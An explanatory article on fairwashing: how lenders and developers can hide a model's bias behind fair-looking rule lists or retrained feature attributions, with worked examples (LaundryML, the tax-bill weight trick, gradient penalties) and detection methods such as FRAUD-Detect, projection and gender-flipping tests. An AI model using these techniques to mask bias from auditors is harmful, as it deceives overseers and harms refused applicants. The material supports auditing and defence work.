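# Editing Model Explanations and Representations: Hiding Bias or Correcting It

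## Explanations, internal representations and two kinds of edit

Banks, employers and courts use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. Many of these models are too complex for anyone to follow a decision from start to finish, so researchers have built tools that explain a model's decisions or measure what goes on inside it. Auditors use these tools to look for bias and other faults. A developer can change what the tools show by repairing a fault, or by hiding it and leaving the model as it was.

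Suppose an auditor tells a lender that its credit model relies on gender, and the lender later presents a new explanation of the model in which gender no longer appears. Either the lending decisions have changed or only the explanation has. The new explanation could be identical in both cases, so the auditor can't use it to tell which happened. The auditor needs evidence from the decisions themselves or from inside the model.

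"Fairwashing" is the usual name for the dishonest version. The word is related to "whitewashing" and "greenwashing", and the fair trade movement used it before computer scientists did. Doherty and Davies (2012), in *Where now for fair trade*, applied it to companies that profit from an association with fair trade while doing very little to live up to it. Fairtrade ANZ's *Making sense of fair claims* warns shoppers in Australia and New Zealand about the practice. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, gave the word its machine-learning sense of promoting the false perception that a model respects some ethical value. They were considering a company that fears an audit. According to TISL's *Fairwashing in machine learning* (2019), a research laboratory's summary of the study, European data-protection rules left such a company room to fairwash because they required explanations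 of important automated decisions without specifying what makes an explanation valid.

### Explanations

An explanation of a complex model is separate from the model itself. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat every explanation of a prediction as a model that approximates the original in a simpler form. A developer can therefore change the explanation without changing the original model.

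A surrogate model is a simple, readable model that a developer builds to imitate a complex one and offers as an explanation of it. For example, a developer might run a batch of loan applications through the complex model, record its decisions, and fit a short decision tree or a list of if-then rules to them. The surrogate only has to reach mostly the same decisions as the complex model, so it may use different features.

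Attributions work at a finer grain. An attribution is a score for each input feature that is meant to say how much the feature contributed to a decision, so that a refused applicant might see a large negative score beside "existing debt" and a small one beside "age". Three ways of computing the scores recur in the literature:

- Gradient methods measure how far the model's output would move if a feature changed slightly. Integrated gradients, the version in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), adds up these sensitivities along a straight line from a neutral baseline input to the real one, and the scores sum to the difference in output between the two.
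- LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, makes many altered copies of one input, runs each through the model, and fits a simple linear model to the answers, with the closest copies counting most. The weights of that linear model are the attributions.
- SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. It starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the features one at a time, records how the prediction moves at each step, and averages over every order in which the features could come.

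Lundberg and Lee proved that, within a broad class of methods, only one set of scores meets three reasonable conditions. Their proof doesn't settle which attribution is right, because somebody still has to choose what to substitute for a feature that the method has not yet revealed, and that choice changes the scores. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) point out that different implementations of the Shapley value give significantly different results, and that a "true internal reason" for a model's decision generally does not exist. A bank that has to explain a refusal therefore usually has several defensible explanations to choose from.

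### Fidelity and the demographic parity gap

Two numbers come up whenever someone offers a surrogate as evidence of fairness. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate gives the same output as the model it explains. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups in the rate of favourable decisions. In symbols it is |P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0)|, where ŷ = 1 stands for an approval and s marks the group. Take an invented lender with 100 applicants, half of them men and half women:

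| | Men approved (of 50) | Women approved (of 50) | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit model | 30 (60%) | 15 (30%) | 30 points |
| Surrogate | 25 (50%) | 20 (40%) | 10 points |

The surrogate refuses five men whom the model approves and approves five women whom the model refuses. It agrees with the model on the other 90 applicants, so its fidelity is 90%. Anyone who reads only the surrogate will think the approval gap between men and women is 10 points, when the model's gap is 30. If the groups are the same size, a surrogate with fidelity F can understate the gap by up to 2(1 − F), which is 20 points here.

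The problem is worse when the groups differ in size. Suppose the lender has 90 male applicants and approves 54 of them (60%), and has 10 female applicants and approves 3 (30%). A surrogate that differs from the model only by approving three more women has a fidelity of 97% and a gap of zero. High fidelity is thus weak evidence that a surrogate shows the model's bias, and weakest where one group is small. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that a developer can search for a surrogate by optimising for fidelity and apparent fairness together. The 2019 fairwashing study did this with rule lists. Reducing the apparent gap tends to lower fidelity somewhat. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2021) studies this trade-off.

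The gap in approval rates is an imperfect measure of fairness, because two groups may differ in ways that bear legitimately on a loan. Other measures compare error rates instead. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, note the known result that the main group measures cannot all be satisfied at once when the groups' underlying rates differ. This is less of a problem for judging an edit, because the auditor can compare the same measure before and after it.

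### Representations and behaviour

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer encodes the input as a long vector of numbers, called activations, which is the model's representation of the input at that layer. Many properties of the input correspond at least roughly to directions in the space of these vectors. For example, representations of women's CVs might lie further along one direction than those of men's. This is a simplification. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, cites work in which curved surfaces fit some concepts better than straight lines do.

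Researchers look for such properties by training a probe, a small classifier (often a logistic regression) that predicts a property such as gender from the activations. If the probe predicts gender well on new inputs, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. If the probe fails, the information could still be present, because a different kind of classifier might succeed. The auditor also has to choose the property in advance, which *Probing Classifiers* (2021) treats as an inherent limit of the method. A probe for gender will therefore not find a bias that nobody thought to look for.

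A steering vector is a direction in activation space that a developer adds to or removes from a model's activations as it runs to change its behaviour. Developers commonly compute the vector by subtracting the average activations on examples of an unwanted behaviour from the average on examples of a preferred one. The software then replaces the activations h with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. If steering along a probe's direction reliably changes the model's decisions, that is evidence that the direction influences them. The probe alone could not provide this evidence.

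*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that steering does not change the model's parameters. The edit therefore lasts only while someone applies it, and an auditor who receives only the weights examines a different system from the one customers use.

Behaviour is what the model outputs in use, in this case its decisions about who gets a loan. A developer can change it directly, by retraining on different data or moving the approval threshold, or indirectly, by editing the representations from which the model computes its decision. Editing a surrogate does not change the model's behaviour. Edits aimed at attributions are harder to classify. A developer might retrain the model with a penalty on gender's attribution score either to stop it from relying on gender or to conceal that it does. Such a penalty was used to hide the bias of a published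 credit model.

### Cosmetic, substantive and partial edits

A cosmetic edit changes the results an auditor's instrument gives but not how the model behaves in use. The lender's edit is cosmetic if gender vanishes from the explanation and the same people still get loans. A substantive edit changes the model's behaviour, and the change holds on new inputs and on measures not used to make the edit. Separate measures are needed because training against one measure usually improves it, whether or not the others improve. If the lender retrained its model to lower gender's SHAP score, a smaller gender gap in approvals among next month's applicants would be evidence of a correction, but a lower SHAP score would not.

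Many edits fall between these two kinds. A partial edit really changes the model's behaviour, but only on some inputs, or only until small later changes to the model undo it. The lender's new model might treat salaried women and men alike but still refuse self-employed women, or the old pattern might return after a routine update on fresh data. Steering vectors are prone to working on only some inputs. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction found on one dataset or task may not carry over to another.

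None of these definitions depends on motive, so an honest developer can make a cosmetic edit by accident. Suppose the lender's engineers delete the gender column in good faith and retrain the model, but the data still includes occupation, which is correlated with gender. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model whose features are assumed to be independent, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. A deleted feature has no weight, so gender's score is zero whatever happens to approvals. If occupation carries enough of the same information, the approval gap barely changes. Popoola and Sheppard call this proxy leakage. They also describe how simple approximations such as LIME fit minority groups less faithfully because those groups are in sparse regions of the data. An explanation can then unintentionally misrepresent how the model treats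 a minority.

A dishonest developer can choose the same outcome deliberately, and may not need to change the model. Goethals and colleagues note that a bank can switch to another explanation method, change the settings of its current one, or rerun a method with a random component until it gives a convenient answer. Each explanation remains technically correct. Their analysis covers only providers who choose knowingly, which makes sense for a study of manipulation, but the effect on a refused applicant is the same whether the choice was deliberate or accidental. Motive matters for blame, and perhaps for how hard an auditor should look, but a company that acts only out of fear of an audit may still make a thorough correction.

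### What an auditor can see

How well an auditor can tell these edits apart depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights and activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) also counts access to gradients and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it a little further) as white-box access. Grey-box access is anything in between, and one generous form lets the auditor run any analysis on the model but not copy it. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers surrounding material such as training data, source code and the developer's internal test results.

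*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit should have at least black-box access. It holds that outputs are concrete evidence about the particular system under audit, and that the results are sure to match how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues cast doubt on the second claim by pointing out that a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

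Popoola and Sheppard argue that no explanation method that uses only a model's outputs can certify that the model reasons fairly. Their proof sketch uses a model that acts fairly on the points the auditor queries and unfairly on real customers, so its explanations exactly match a fair model's. This works only if the auditor's queries differ from real applications. An auditor who samples the lender's actual applicants, without the lender knowing which ones, can still measure the gap in decisions, but not the reasons for it.

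White-box access is worthwhile when an auditor needs to know why a model makes its decisions. As Barez and colleagues stress, two models with identical outputs on every test may compute them quite differently. One may use sound features while the other uses a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs, and telling them apart before the shortcut fails requires access to the activations. But a developer who knows which probe of the activations the auditor will use can train the model until that probe finds nothing, and the model's decisions may not change.

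## A fair rule list offered as the explanation of an unfair classifier

The simplest way to hide a model's bias is to leave the model unchanged and pick an explanation that makes it look fair. Aïvodji and colleagues automated this in 2019 with LaundryML, an algorithm that searches for rule lists that closely imitate an unfair model but look fairer.

A rule list is a sequence of if-then rules with a default at the end. The first rule that fits a person settles the prediction, and the default covers everyone whom no rule fits. Aïvodji, Ferry and colleagues (2021), in *FairCORELS, an Open-Source Library for Learning Fair Rule Lists*, give an example that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. In plain words it runs:

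1. If the person has capital gains of about $5,100 or more, predict a high income.
2. Otherwise, if capital losses fall between about $1,880 and $1,980, predict a high income.
3. Otherwise, if the person is a high-school graduate with capital losses of at most $1,534, predict a low income.
4. Otherwise, if the person has a white-collar job and works more than 40 hours a week, predict a high income.
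5. Otherwise, predict a low income.

Such a list makes an attractive explanation because anyone can follow it by hand. Its rules don't include gender, but the shares of men and women for whom it predicts a high income differ by 7.3 percentage points.

### How LaundryML searches

LaundryML builds on CORELS, an algorithm that finds the rule list with the best balance of accuracy and brevity. CORELS minimises the misclassification rate plus λK, where K is the number of rules and λ is the penalty for each rule. It arranges the possible lists as a tree in which each branch adds one more rule, and it stops searching a branch once it can prove that no longer list on that branch will beat the best list found so far.

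To turn this into a search for explanations, LaundryML uses the unfair model's decisions as the labels. Misclassification then means disagreement with the model, or one minus fidelity. LaundryML also adds the list's own demographic parity gap to the score:

(1 − β) · misclassification + β · unfairness + λK

The setting β ranges from 0 to 1. At 0, the search selects for the most faithful short list, regardless of the gap. At 0.5, a one-point gap counts as much as a one-point loss of fidelity, so if two lists are the same length and one has a gap two points smaller but fidelity one point lower, that list scores better.

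A developer will usually want several lists to choose from, because the one with the best score may read oddly or rely on a rule that people would question. LaundryML therefore takes the best list, bans one of its conditions, and searches again. It does this for each condition in turn, adds the new lists to a queue, takes the best list from the queue, and repeats. This gives the developer a ranked set of explanations for the same decisions.

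### Results on income and reoffending

Aïvodji and colleagues tried this on two datasets common in fairness research. Adult Income covers 32,561 people from the 1994 US census. The task is the income prediction above, and the sensitive attribute is gender. ProPublica Recidivism, which later studies call COMPAS, covers 6,167 offenders from Florida. The task is to predict who will reoffend within two years, and the sensitive attribute is race.

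The researchers split each dataset into three parts. They trained a random forest, a hard-to-read model that combines many decision trees, on the first part and used it as the unfair model. The second part represented a "suing group", people who have complained about their decisions and demanded an explanation. LaundryML fitted its lists to the forest's decisions about this group. The third part was the test set. With two values of λ, six of β and 50 lists for each combination, the search produced up to 600 candidates per dataset. The researchers discarded every list with more than half the forest's gap, then kept the remaining list with the highest fidelity.

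| | Adult Income | ProPublica Recidivism |
|---|---|---|
| Forest's gap in the suing group | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Chosen list's gap | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Chosen list's fidelity | 0.908 | 0.748 |
| Importance rank of the sensitive attribute, forest → list | 2nd → last | 5th → 13th |

The ranks come from FairML, an auditing tool that orders features by their influence on a model's output and needs only black-box access. An auditor who ran it on the Adult rule list instead of the forest would conclude that gender hardly mattered.

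The selection rule guaranteed that the gap would at least halve, so the real finding is how much fidelity the rule lists kept. Fidelity remained high on Adult, but the ProPublica list's predictions differ from the forest's for one person in four. An auditor who asked for that list's fidelity would have good reason to reject it.

LaundryML can also explain one decision at a time. The researchers tested this on 2,634 women in the Adult suing group whom the forest had classed as low earners and whose neighbourhoods had a gap above 0.05. Each woman's neighbourhood was the 10% of the group most similar to her. With β at 0.9, the algorithm found a list for every woman that reproduced her result and had no gap in her neighbourhood. A list that predicts a low income for everyone would also meet both conditions, so an explanation that only has to match a single decision is almost no evidence about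 bias.

### Why high fidelity proves little

As the invented lender showed, a surrogate with high fidelity can still hide much of a gap, especially when one group is small. The limit for groups of any size comes from scoring each person +1 if only the surrogate approves them, −1 if only the model does, and 0 if the two agree. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* that the surrogate's gap minus the model's gap equals the difference between the two groups' average scores. If the surrogate disagrees with the model about a share d₁ of men and d₂ of women, the men's average must lie between −d₁ and d₁ and the women's between −d₂ and d₂, so the surrogate's gap can differ from the model's by up to d₁ + d₂.

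On Adult, the gap fell by 0.072. If a third of the people are women, a surrogate could achieve this by predicting a high income for an extra 7.2% of women and changing nothing else. Those women are 2.4% of everyone, so fidelity would still be 97.6%. LaundryML's list disagreed with the forest about 9.2% of people, nearly four times as many. Most of that disagreement probably came from approximating the forest with a few rules rather than from hiding the gap.

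A surrogate with 100% fidelity has the same gap as the model it explains, but its stated reasons can still differ from the model's real ones. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) proved this in *How do I fool you?* with a model that uses a prohibited feature and a surrogate that uses a permitted one. The two features are perfectly correlated, so the model and the surrogate agree on every person's prediction.

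They then measured how such an explanation affects people's trust in a model. They built a bail model that used race and gender but ignored earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court, two features that law students had said it should use. Each of 41 law students saw either the model's own rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Of those who saw the real rules, 9.1% said yes. One explanation, with a fidelity of 98.2%, left out race and gender and included the two features the students wanted, and 88% of those who saw it said yes. Another had a fidelity of 98.9% but kept race and gender, and only 10% of those who saw it said yes.

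About ten students saw each version, so one answer moves a percentage by roughly ten points, which is far too little to explain the contrast. The students judged the model by the features they saw, even though the instructions warned them that the explanations showed only correlations.

### The same search as a correction

Optimising LaundryML's objective is not dishonest in itself. The same kind of search produces a fairer classifier if a developer fits the rule list to the true outcomes in the data instead of the model's decisions, and then uses the list to make the decisions. FairCORELS, by a team that includes two of LaundryML's creators, does this. It minimises misclassification, measured against the true outcomes, plus λK, and it caps the gap, whereas LaundryML penalises it.

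The five-step list at the start of this section came from FairCORELS with the ceiling switched off. It was right for 81.7% of people in the test data and had a gap of 7.3 points. With a strict ceiling, FairCORELS found a list with 79.2% accuracy and a gap of 0.4 points, but that split of the data was lucky, and the gap averaged 1.4 points over five splits. Predicting a low income for everyone gives about 75% accuracy and no gap. Using the fair list changes the predictions people receive, but it gives up more than a third of the accuracy that the unconstrained list gained over that constant guess.

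The same tool can serve either use. When Aïvodji and colleagues returned to fairwashing in 2021, they made their deceptive rule lists by training FairCORELS on a model's decisions instead of true outcomes. Lakkaraju and Bastani likewise used one tool to make both their biased bail model and its misleading explanations, changing the labels to switch between them.

An auditor who receives a fair rule list should therefore ask which model makes the decisions. The gap on Adult is 0.058 if the list makes them and 0.13 if the forest does, in which case the list is a cosmetic edit. A company could move from the second case to the first by replacing the forest with its published list, which would change the outcome for about 9% of the suing group. To tell which model is in use, the auditor needs the decisions that people received or a proof of which model the company has deployed.

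### New complainants and updated models

A company that fairwashes for one group of complainants will probably face another group later, and by then it may have updated its model. An auditor might hope that an explanation tailored to the first group would fail for a new group or an updated model. The original LaundryML experiments gave some support for this hope, since fidelity was slightly lower on the test set than in the suing group.

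In the 2021 study, Aïvodji and colleagues tested the hope on a larger scale. They used four datasets, four kinds of unfair model, three kinds of surrogate and four measures of fairness, and averaged the results over ten random splits. They first confirmed that the attack works widely. Logistic regression surrogates could show less than half the model's unfairness while keeping fidelity above 92% on Adult, 96% on data from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign, 81% on COMPAS and 90% on Taiwanese credit card records. The credit card result is less striking because the models' approval gaps on that dataset were only two or three percentage points.

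The surrogates' fidelity and apparent fairness on the test set, made up of people they had not been fitted to, were close to those in the suing group. An auditor who held back a second group would therefore catch only the minority of cases in which fidelity dropped sharply. The surrogates generalized because making a fairwashed surrogate is the same task as training a fair classifier on the model's decisions, so any technique that helps a fair classifier stay fair on new people also helps a fairwasher.

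The evidence on updated models is weaker. The researchers fitted a surrogate to one model and measured its fidelity to the other three. In one of their examples, a surrogate with 95% fidelity to a neural network on Adult had 93% to 95% fidelity to the others. But all four models had learned the same task from the same data, so they probably agreed about most people. The example also hid very little unfairness, because it capped the difference in false positive rates between men and women at 0.05, and the neural network's own difference was about 0.06. It shows that a surrogate can remain faithful after a model update, but it is much weaker evidence that a heavily fairwashed surrogate can.

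Because fidelity was such a poor guide, the study proposed measuring the risk by computing the lowest and highest gap that any surrogate of a given type and minimum fidelity could have. The arithmetic above gives only an outer limit, because it assumes a free choice of whose outcome to change, whereas a simple surrogate has to treat everyone who fits a rule or formula alike. If every surrogate with a fidelity of 95% has a gap close to the model's, a developer can do little to hide bias, and the explanation deserves some trust. If the range runs from almost nothing to well above the model's gap, the gap in the explanation reflects the developer's choice of surrogate. The range was wider on Adult than on COMPAS, which is consistent with the earlier experiments, where hiding bias reduced fidelity less on Adult.

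### What the disagreements give away

To hide a gap between groups, a surrogate must give some people different predictions than the model does, and an auditor can check who those people are. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) presents a detector based on this idea. It first argues that nobody can completely rule out fairwashing while the model itself is unfair.

Let T be the share of people approved by the model whom the surrogate also approves, and F the share of people refused by the model whom the surrogate approves. If both rates are the same for men and women, the surrogate's gap is (T − F) times the model's gap. With T at 0.90 and F at 0.05, a gap of 20 points shrinks to 17. An imperfect surrogate whose error rates are the same for both groups therefore understates the bias, even if its developer is honest. The argument is narrower than the paper's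 word "impossible" suggests, because a surrogate with uneven errors can match or exceed the model's gap. Still, a somewhat smaller gap in the explanation does not prove manipulation.

The same formula also works against the fairwasher. For the surrogate's gap to reach zero while the model's does not, either T must equal F, in which case the surrogate ignores the model's decisions altogether, or the rates must differ between the groups. FRAUD-Detect, the detector that Shamsabadi and colleagues built, looks for that difference. It needs only the complainants' data, the decisions they received and the surrogate's output for each of them. For the invented lender with 50 male and 50 female applicants, the rates look like this:

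| Surrogate approves | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Of those the model approved (T) | 25 of 30 (83%) | 15 of 15 (100%) |
| Of those the model refused (F) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 5 of 35 (14%) |

The surrogate has a fidelity of 90% for both men and women, so comparing fidelity by group would not reveal a problem. The direction of the errors does, because whenever the surrogate disagrees with the classifier, it refuses men and approves women. FRAUD-Detect summarizes such a table using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and flags the surrogate if the divergence exceeds a threshold.

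In the experiments, the divergence rose as the fairwashing became more severe. For decision trees that imitated a random forest on COMPAS, halving the apparent gap quadrupled the divergence. The size of the increase varied with the dataset and the model, so a threshold that suits one case may not suit another.

A developer who knows the test can limit the search to faithful surrogates whose divergence stays under the threshold, then choose the one with the smallest gap. Shamsabadi and colleagues tried this against a COMPAS model with a gap of 0.214. With a threshold of 0.2, the developer could show a gap of zero and escape detection. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap the developer could show was 0.107. The researchers call the detector robust based on results like the second one. That seems generous, because 0.107 is half of 0.214, and halving the gap was the standard of success in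 the earlier fairwashing studies.

Lowering the threshold further would constrain the developer more but also flag honest surrogates. Balagopalan and colleagues trained ordinary surrogates, with no attempt to deceive, and found that the fidelity of their decision trees on Adult differed between men and women by 3.4 to 4.5 points. Rebalancing the training data between groups did not reliably remove such differences. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) also argues that a large difference between groups can suggest fairwashing, but that any imperfect surrogate will show some difference.

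An auditor who only wants to know whether the decisions are biased doesn't need the detector. The auditor can calculate the model's gap from the decisions the complainants received and their group memberships, which FRAUD-Detect requires anyway. In these experiments the suing group was a random sample, but real complainants select themselves and are mostly people who were refused, so the gap among them may differ from the gap among all applicants. The auditor needs a wider sample to get a representative figure, and a company that supplies the sample can manipulate that too.

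Individual disagreements between the model and the rules are useful even without a representative sample or a threshold. The model refused five women whom the lender's published rules would approve. Each of them can point to the rules and ask why she did not get the loan. The lender must then admit either that it made a mistake in her case or that it does not decide by those rules.

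## Feature attributions: concealing a biased credit model and removing shortcuts

An auditor who distrusts rule lists can ask for feature attributions instead. These are harder to fake in one respect, because they come from the model that makes the decisions and not from a fairer stand-in. But a developer can edit that model to shrink gender's attribution score without changing its decisions. Engineers use a nearly identical training objective to shrink a feature's score for honest reasons, when a model relies on something it should ignore.

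### Hiding gender behind a tax bill

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, imagine a bank that decides on loans by logistic regression. This kind of model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total, called the log-odds, into a probability of approval. The bank uses two features. Gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, and income runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest income in the data. The formula is:

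log-odds = 0.9 · gender + 0.1 · income

Income adds at most 0.1, so every man's log-odds lie between 0.9 and 1.0 and every woman's between −0.9 and −0.8. If the bank approves anyone with a probability above 50% (log-odds above zero), it approves every man and refuses every woman. The gradient attributions of such a model are its weights, so they reveal the bias.

The bank then adds a third feature, the tax each applicant pays. The example assumes a flat tax of 40%, so 0.4 · income − taxes is zero for every applicant. The bank can multiply this expression by any number and add it to the formula without changing anyone's result. Anders and colleagues multiply it by 1,000:

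log-odds = 0.9 · gender + 0.1 · income + 1,000 · (0.4 · income − taxes)

Collecting the terms gives weights of 0.9 on gender, 400.1 on income and −1,000 on taxes. Take a woman with an income of 0.5, who pays 0.2 in tax:

| | Original weight | Original contribution | New weight | New contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Income | 0.1 | 0.05 | 400.1 | 200.05 |
| Taxes | none | none | −1,000 | −200 |
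| Log-odds | | −0.85 | | −0.85 |

Each feature's contribution is its weight times its value, an attribution method known as gradient × input. For logistic regression, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same scores. Gender's share of the total size of the weights falls from 90% to less than 0.1%. In a chart of the new scores, two financial features have tall bars and gender's bar is barely visible.

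Gender's score is −0.9 before and after the edit. The bank makes it look small by giving the two financial features much larger scores that almost cancel. An auditor who knows that taxes depend on income can add the two financial contributions and get 0.05, income's original contribution. This is easy with three features but much harder with several hundred, where nobody may know which ones depend on which.

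Real tax bills don't follow income exactly, and the multiplier magnifies the differences. If an applicant's tax were 0.001 higher than the formula gives, the log-odds would fall by 1, enough to turn a typical approval into a refusal. A careful bank would choose a smaller multiplier. With a multiplier of 10, the weights are 0.9, 4.1 and −10, so gender still has just 6% of the total weight, and the same discrepancy lowers the log-odds by only 0.01.

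### Flipping gender

A counterfactual test can detect the bias hidden in the attributions, and it needs only black-box access to the model. The auditor changes gender from −1 to 1 in the woman's application, leaves everything else alone, and runs the model again. Her log-odds rise from −0.85 to 0.95, a difference of 1.8, and her probability of approval rises from 30% to 72%. The original and edited formulas give the same result because the added expression doesn't contain gender.

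The test also uses a realistic application, since a man with her income and tax bill could easily apply. Changing only her income would not be realistic in this example, but it would show the auditor that something about the formula is odd. If the auditor raised her income by 0.01 and left her tax unchanged, the edited model's log-odds would jump by 4, compared with 0.001 in the original.

Flipping gender detects only a model's direct use of gender. It would miss indirect use through a proxy such as occupation, so the auditor also has to compare approval rates.

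### Why the scores are free to move

The tax trick works because applicants do not fill the space of possible inputs. Three features make a three-dimensional space, but every applicant lies on the plane where taxes are 40% of income. The model's results for applicants determine only how steeply its output changes along this plane, so the bank can choose any slope at right angles to it.

Anders and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose the data have D input features but lie on a surface, possibly curved, with only d dimensions. For any model with bounded gradients and any attributions a developer would like to show, there is another model that gives identical outputs everywhere on the surface and whose gradient attributions differ from the desired ones by a mean squared error of at most d/D.

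The bound comes from counting directions. At each data point, the outputs fix the gradient in the d directions that run along the surface. The gradient is free in the other D − d directions, so the new model can match the desired scores there exactly. The proof rescales all scores to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so the squared error in each fixed direction is at most 1. Summing these d errors and dividing by D gives a bound of d/D. Anders and colleagues proved the same bound for gradient × input and for one form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes the output score backwards through a network's layers to its inputs.

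Images give a developer a lot of freedom to change attribution scores. FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, has 784 pixels per image, but 30 dimensions were enough to approximate the data around each image well, so d/D is about 0.04. In the credit example d/D is 2/3, which guarantees very little freedom. The bank still succeeded because it only needed other scores large enough to obscure gender's, and didn't have to match a particular set.

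The theorem proves that a suitable model exists but doesn't show how to find it. For neural networks, the researchers searched by fine-tuning, penalising any difference between the new model's outputs and the old model's, and between the new attributions and a target picture of the number 42. On three image datasets, the new attribution maps had a similarity of about 0.8 to the target, where 1 means identical. One edited model could produce misleading attributions under gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients at the same time.

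Anders and colleagues put the change in accuracy at about 0.2 points. That is fair for the two easier datasets, but accuracy fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points on CIFAR10, a dataset of colour photographs of animals and vehicles. The edit changed the model's outputs only slightly, though more than the theorem requires.

### Projecting explanations onto the data

The proof also suggests a defence. If the manipulation is at right angles to the data, an auditor can discard that part of the explanation and keep the part that runs along the data. In the credit example, projecting either set of weights onto the plane of real applicants gives about 0.9 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for taxes, so the 1,000 disappears. More generally, two models that agree everywhere on the data surface must have the same projected gradients.

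To do this, the auditor has to know where the surface is. For the simpler image datasets, the researchers fitted a plane to each image and its nearest neighbours in the training set. CIFAR10 images differed too much from their neighbours for that, so the researchers trained autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct images, which took about 48 hours on four GPUs. They expected larger datasets such as ImageNet to be difficult and to need a lot of computation. When they trained a model to manipulate the projected explanations directly, the manipulation was much less successful than with ordinary explanations.

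The defence also depends on having representative data, and a bank's auditor may have to get that data from the bank.

### Retraining a network to hide a feature

A year before the theorem, *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) showed that ordinary fine-tuning can hide a network's bias from feature attributions. The paper describes a developer who finds that an income model is biased and hides the bias because that is less work than fixing it. Heo, Joo and Moon trained a network on the Adult census data, and LRP gave race and sex high importance. They then fine-tuned the network with a penalty that pushed those two scores towards zero, and its accuracy stayed essentially the same.

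Most of their experiments used three well-known image classifiers. One version of the attack penalised the attribution scores of the pixels that had mattered most in the original model. Against Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heatmap from a late layer of the network, it succeeded on 96% to nearly 100% of 10,000 test images. Across all the attacks, the share of images that the model classified correctly on its first guess fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points.

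The researchers then checked whether the fine-tuning had changed what a model relied on. They disturbed the pixels of each image in order of importance and measured how quickly the prediction weakened. When they followed the original heatmap's order, the original and edited models' predictions weakened at almost the same rate. When they followed the new heatmap's order, the predictions weakened more slowly than when they disturbed pixels at random. The edited model was evidently still using the pixels that the original heatmap ranked as important. An auditor could make the comparison with random pixels without access to the original model.

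Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, turned this method on fairness. They took networks trained on four datasets about people, including Adult and COMPAS, and retrained each one with a penalty on the gradient for a single sensitive feature. On Adult, they counted the people for whom gender was among the five most important features, averaging over ten training runs:

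| Attribution method | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 4,485 | 3.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 4,510.5 | 5.3 |
| LIME | 4,029.1 | 28.6 |
| SHAP | 3,821.1 | 0.1 |

The penalty used only the gradient, yet it lowered gender's rank under all six methods tested. Other attacks fool LIME and SHAP by exploiting the artificial inputs those methods generate. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023), a survey, describes averaging several explanation methods as a simple defence. In its example, an attacker alters one image to fool one method. Averaging would be little help against a retrained model that fools all the methods at once.

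Dimanov and colleagues report little change in accuracy, with test accuracy falling by 2.2 to 5.8 points, but their edits changed between 7% and 19% of test predictions. Baniecki and Biecek define model manipulation as changing the explanations while keeping the predictions approximately the same for every input. A COMPAS model that changes its prediction for nearly one person in five fits that definition poorly.

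The retraining also did not consistently make the models fairer. When the researchers compared the models on six measures of fairness before and after retraining, some had become fairer, some had become less fair, and others had barely changed. Gender's low rank in the new attributions did not show which of these had happened.

The retrained models also appear to have kept using the sensitive feature, since they were more accurate than models for which the researchers had held that feature constant. This evidence is indirect, because the models' accuracy could differ for other reasons. Plots of the average prediction for each value of the sensitive feature showed that retraining could change the feature's effect considerably, so the networks had not simply kept their old rule while their explanations changed.

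### A slope of zero at every applicant

A model can use gender heavily and still have a gender gradient of zero. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, but nobody in the bank's data has a gender of 0.99. Suppose the bank replaces 0.9 · gender in its original formula with this expression:

0.45 · (3 · gender − gender³)

For a man, this comes to 0.9, and for a woman, −0.9, so every decision stays the same. But the curve rises only between −1 and 1 and is flat at both values, so the gradient with respect to gender is zero for every applicant. Logistic regression can't produce such a curve from a single gender feature, but a neural network can.

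Projection doesn't help here, because gender's score is zero both before and after it. Flipping gender still moves the log-odds by 1.8. Integrated gradients would also detect the curve if the baseline for gender is zero, because it adds up the slopes between the baseline and the applicant. Dimanov and colleagues lowered integrated-gradients scores too, so their networks must have changed in ways other than this.

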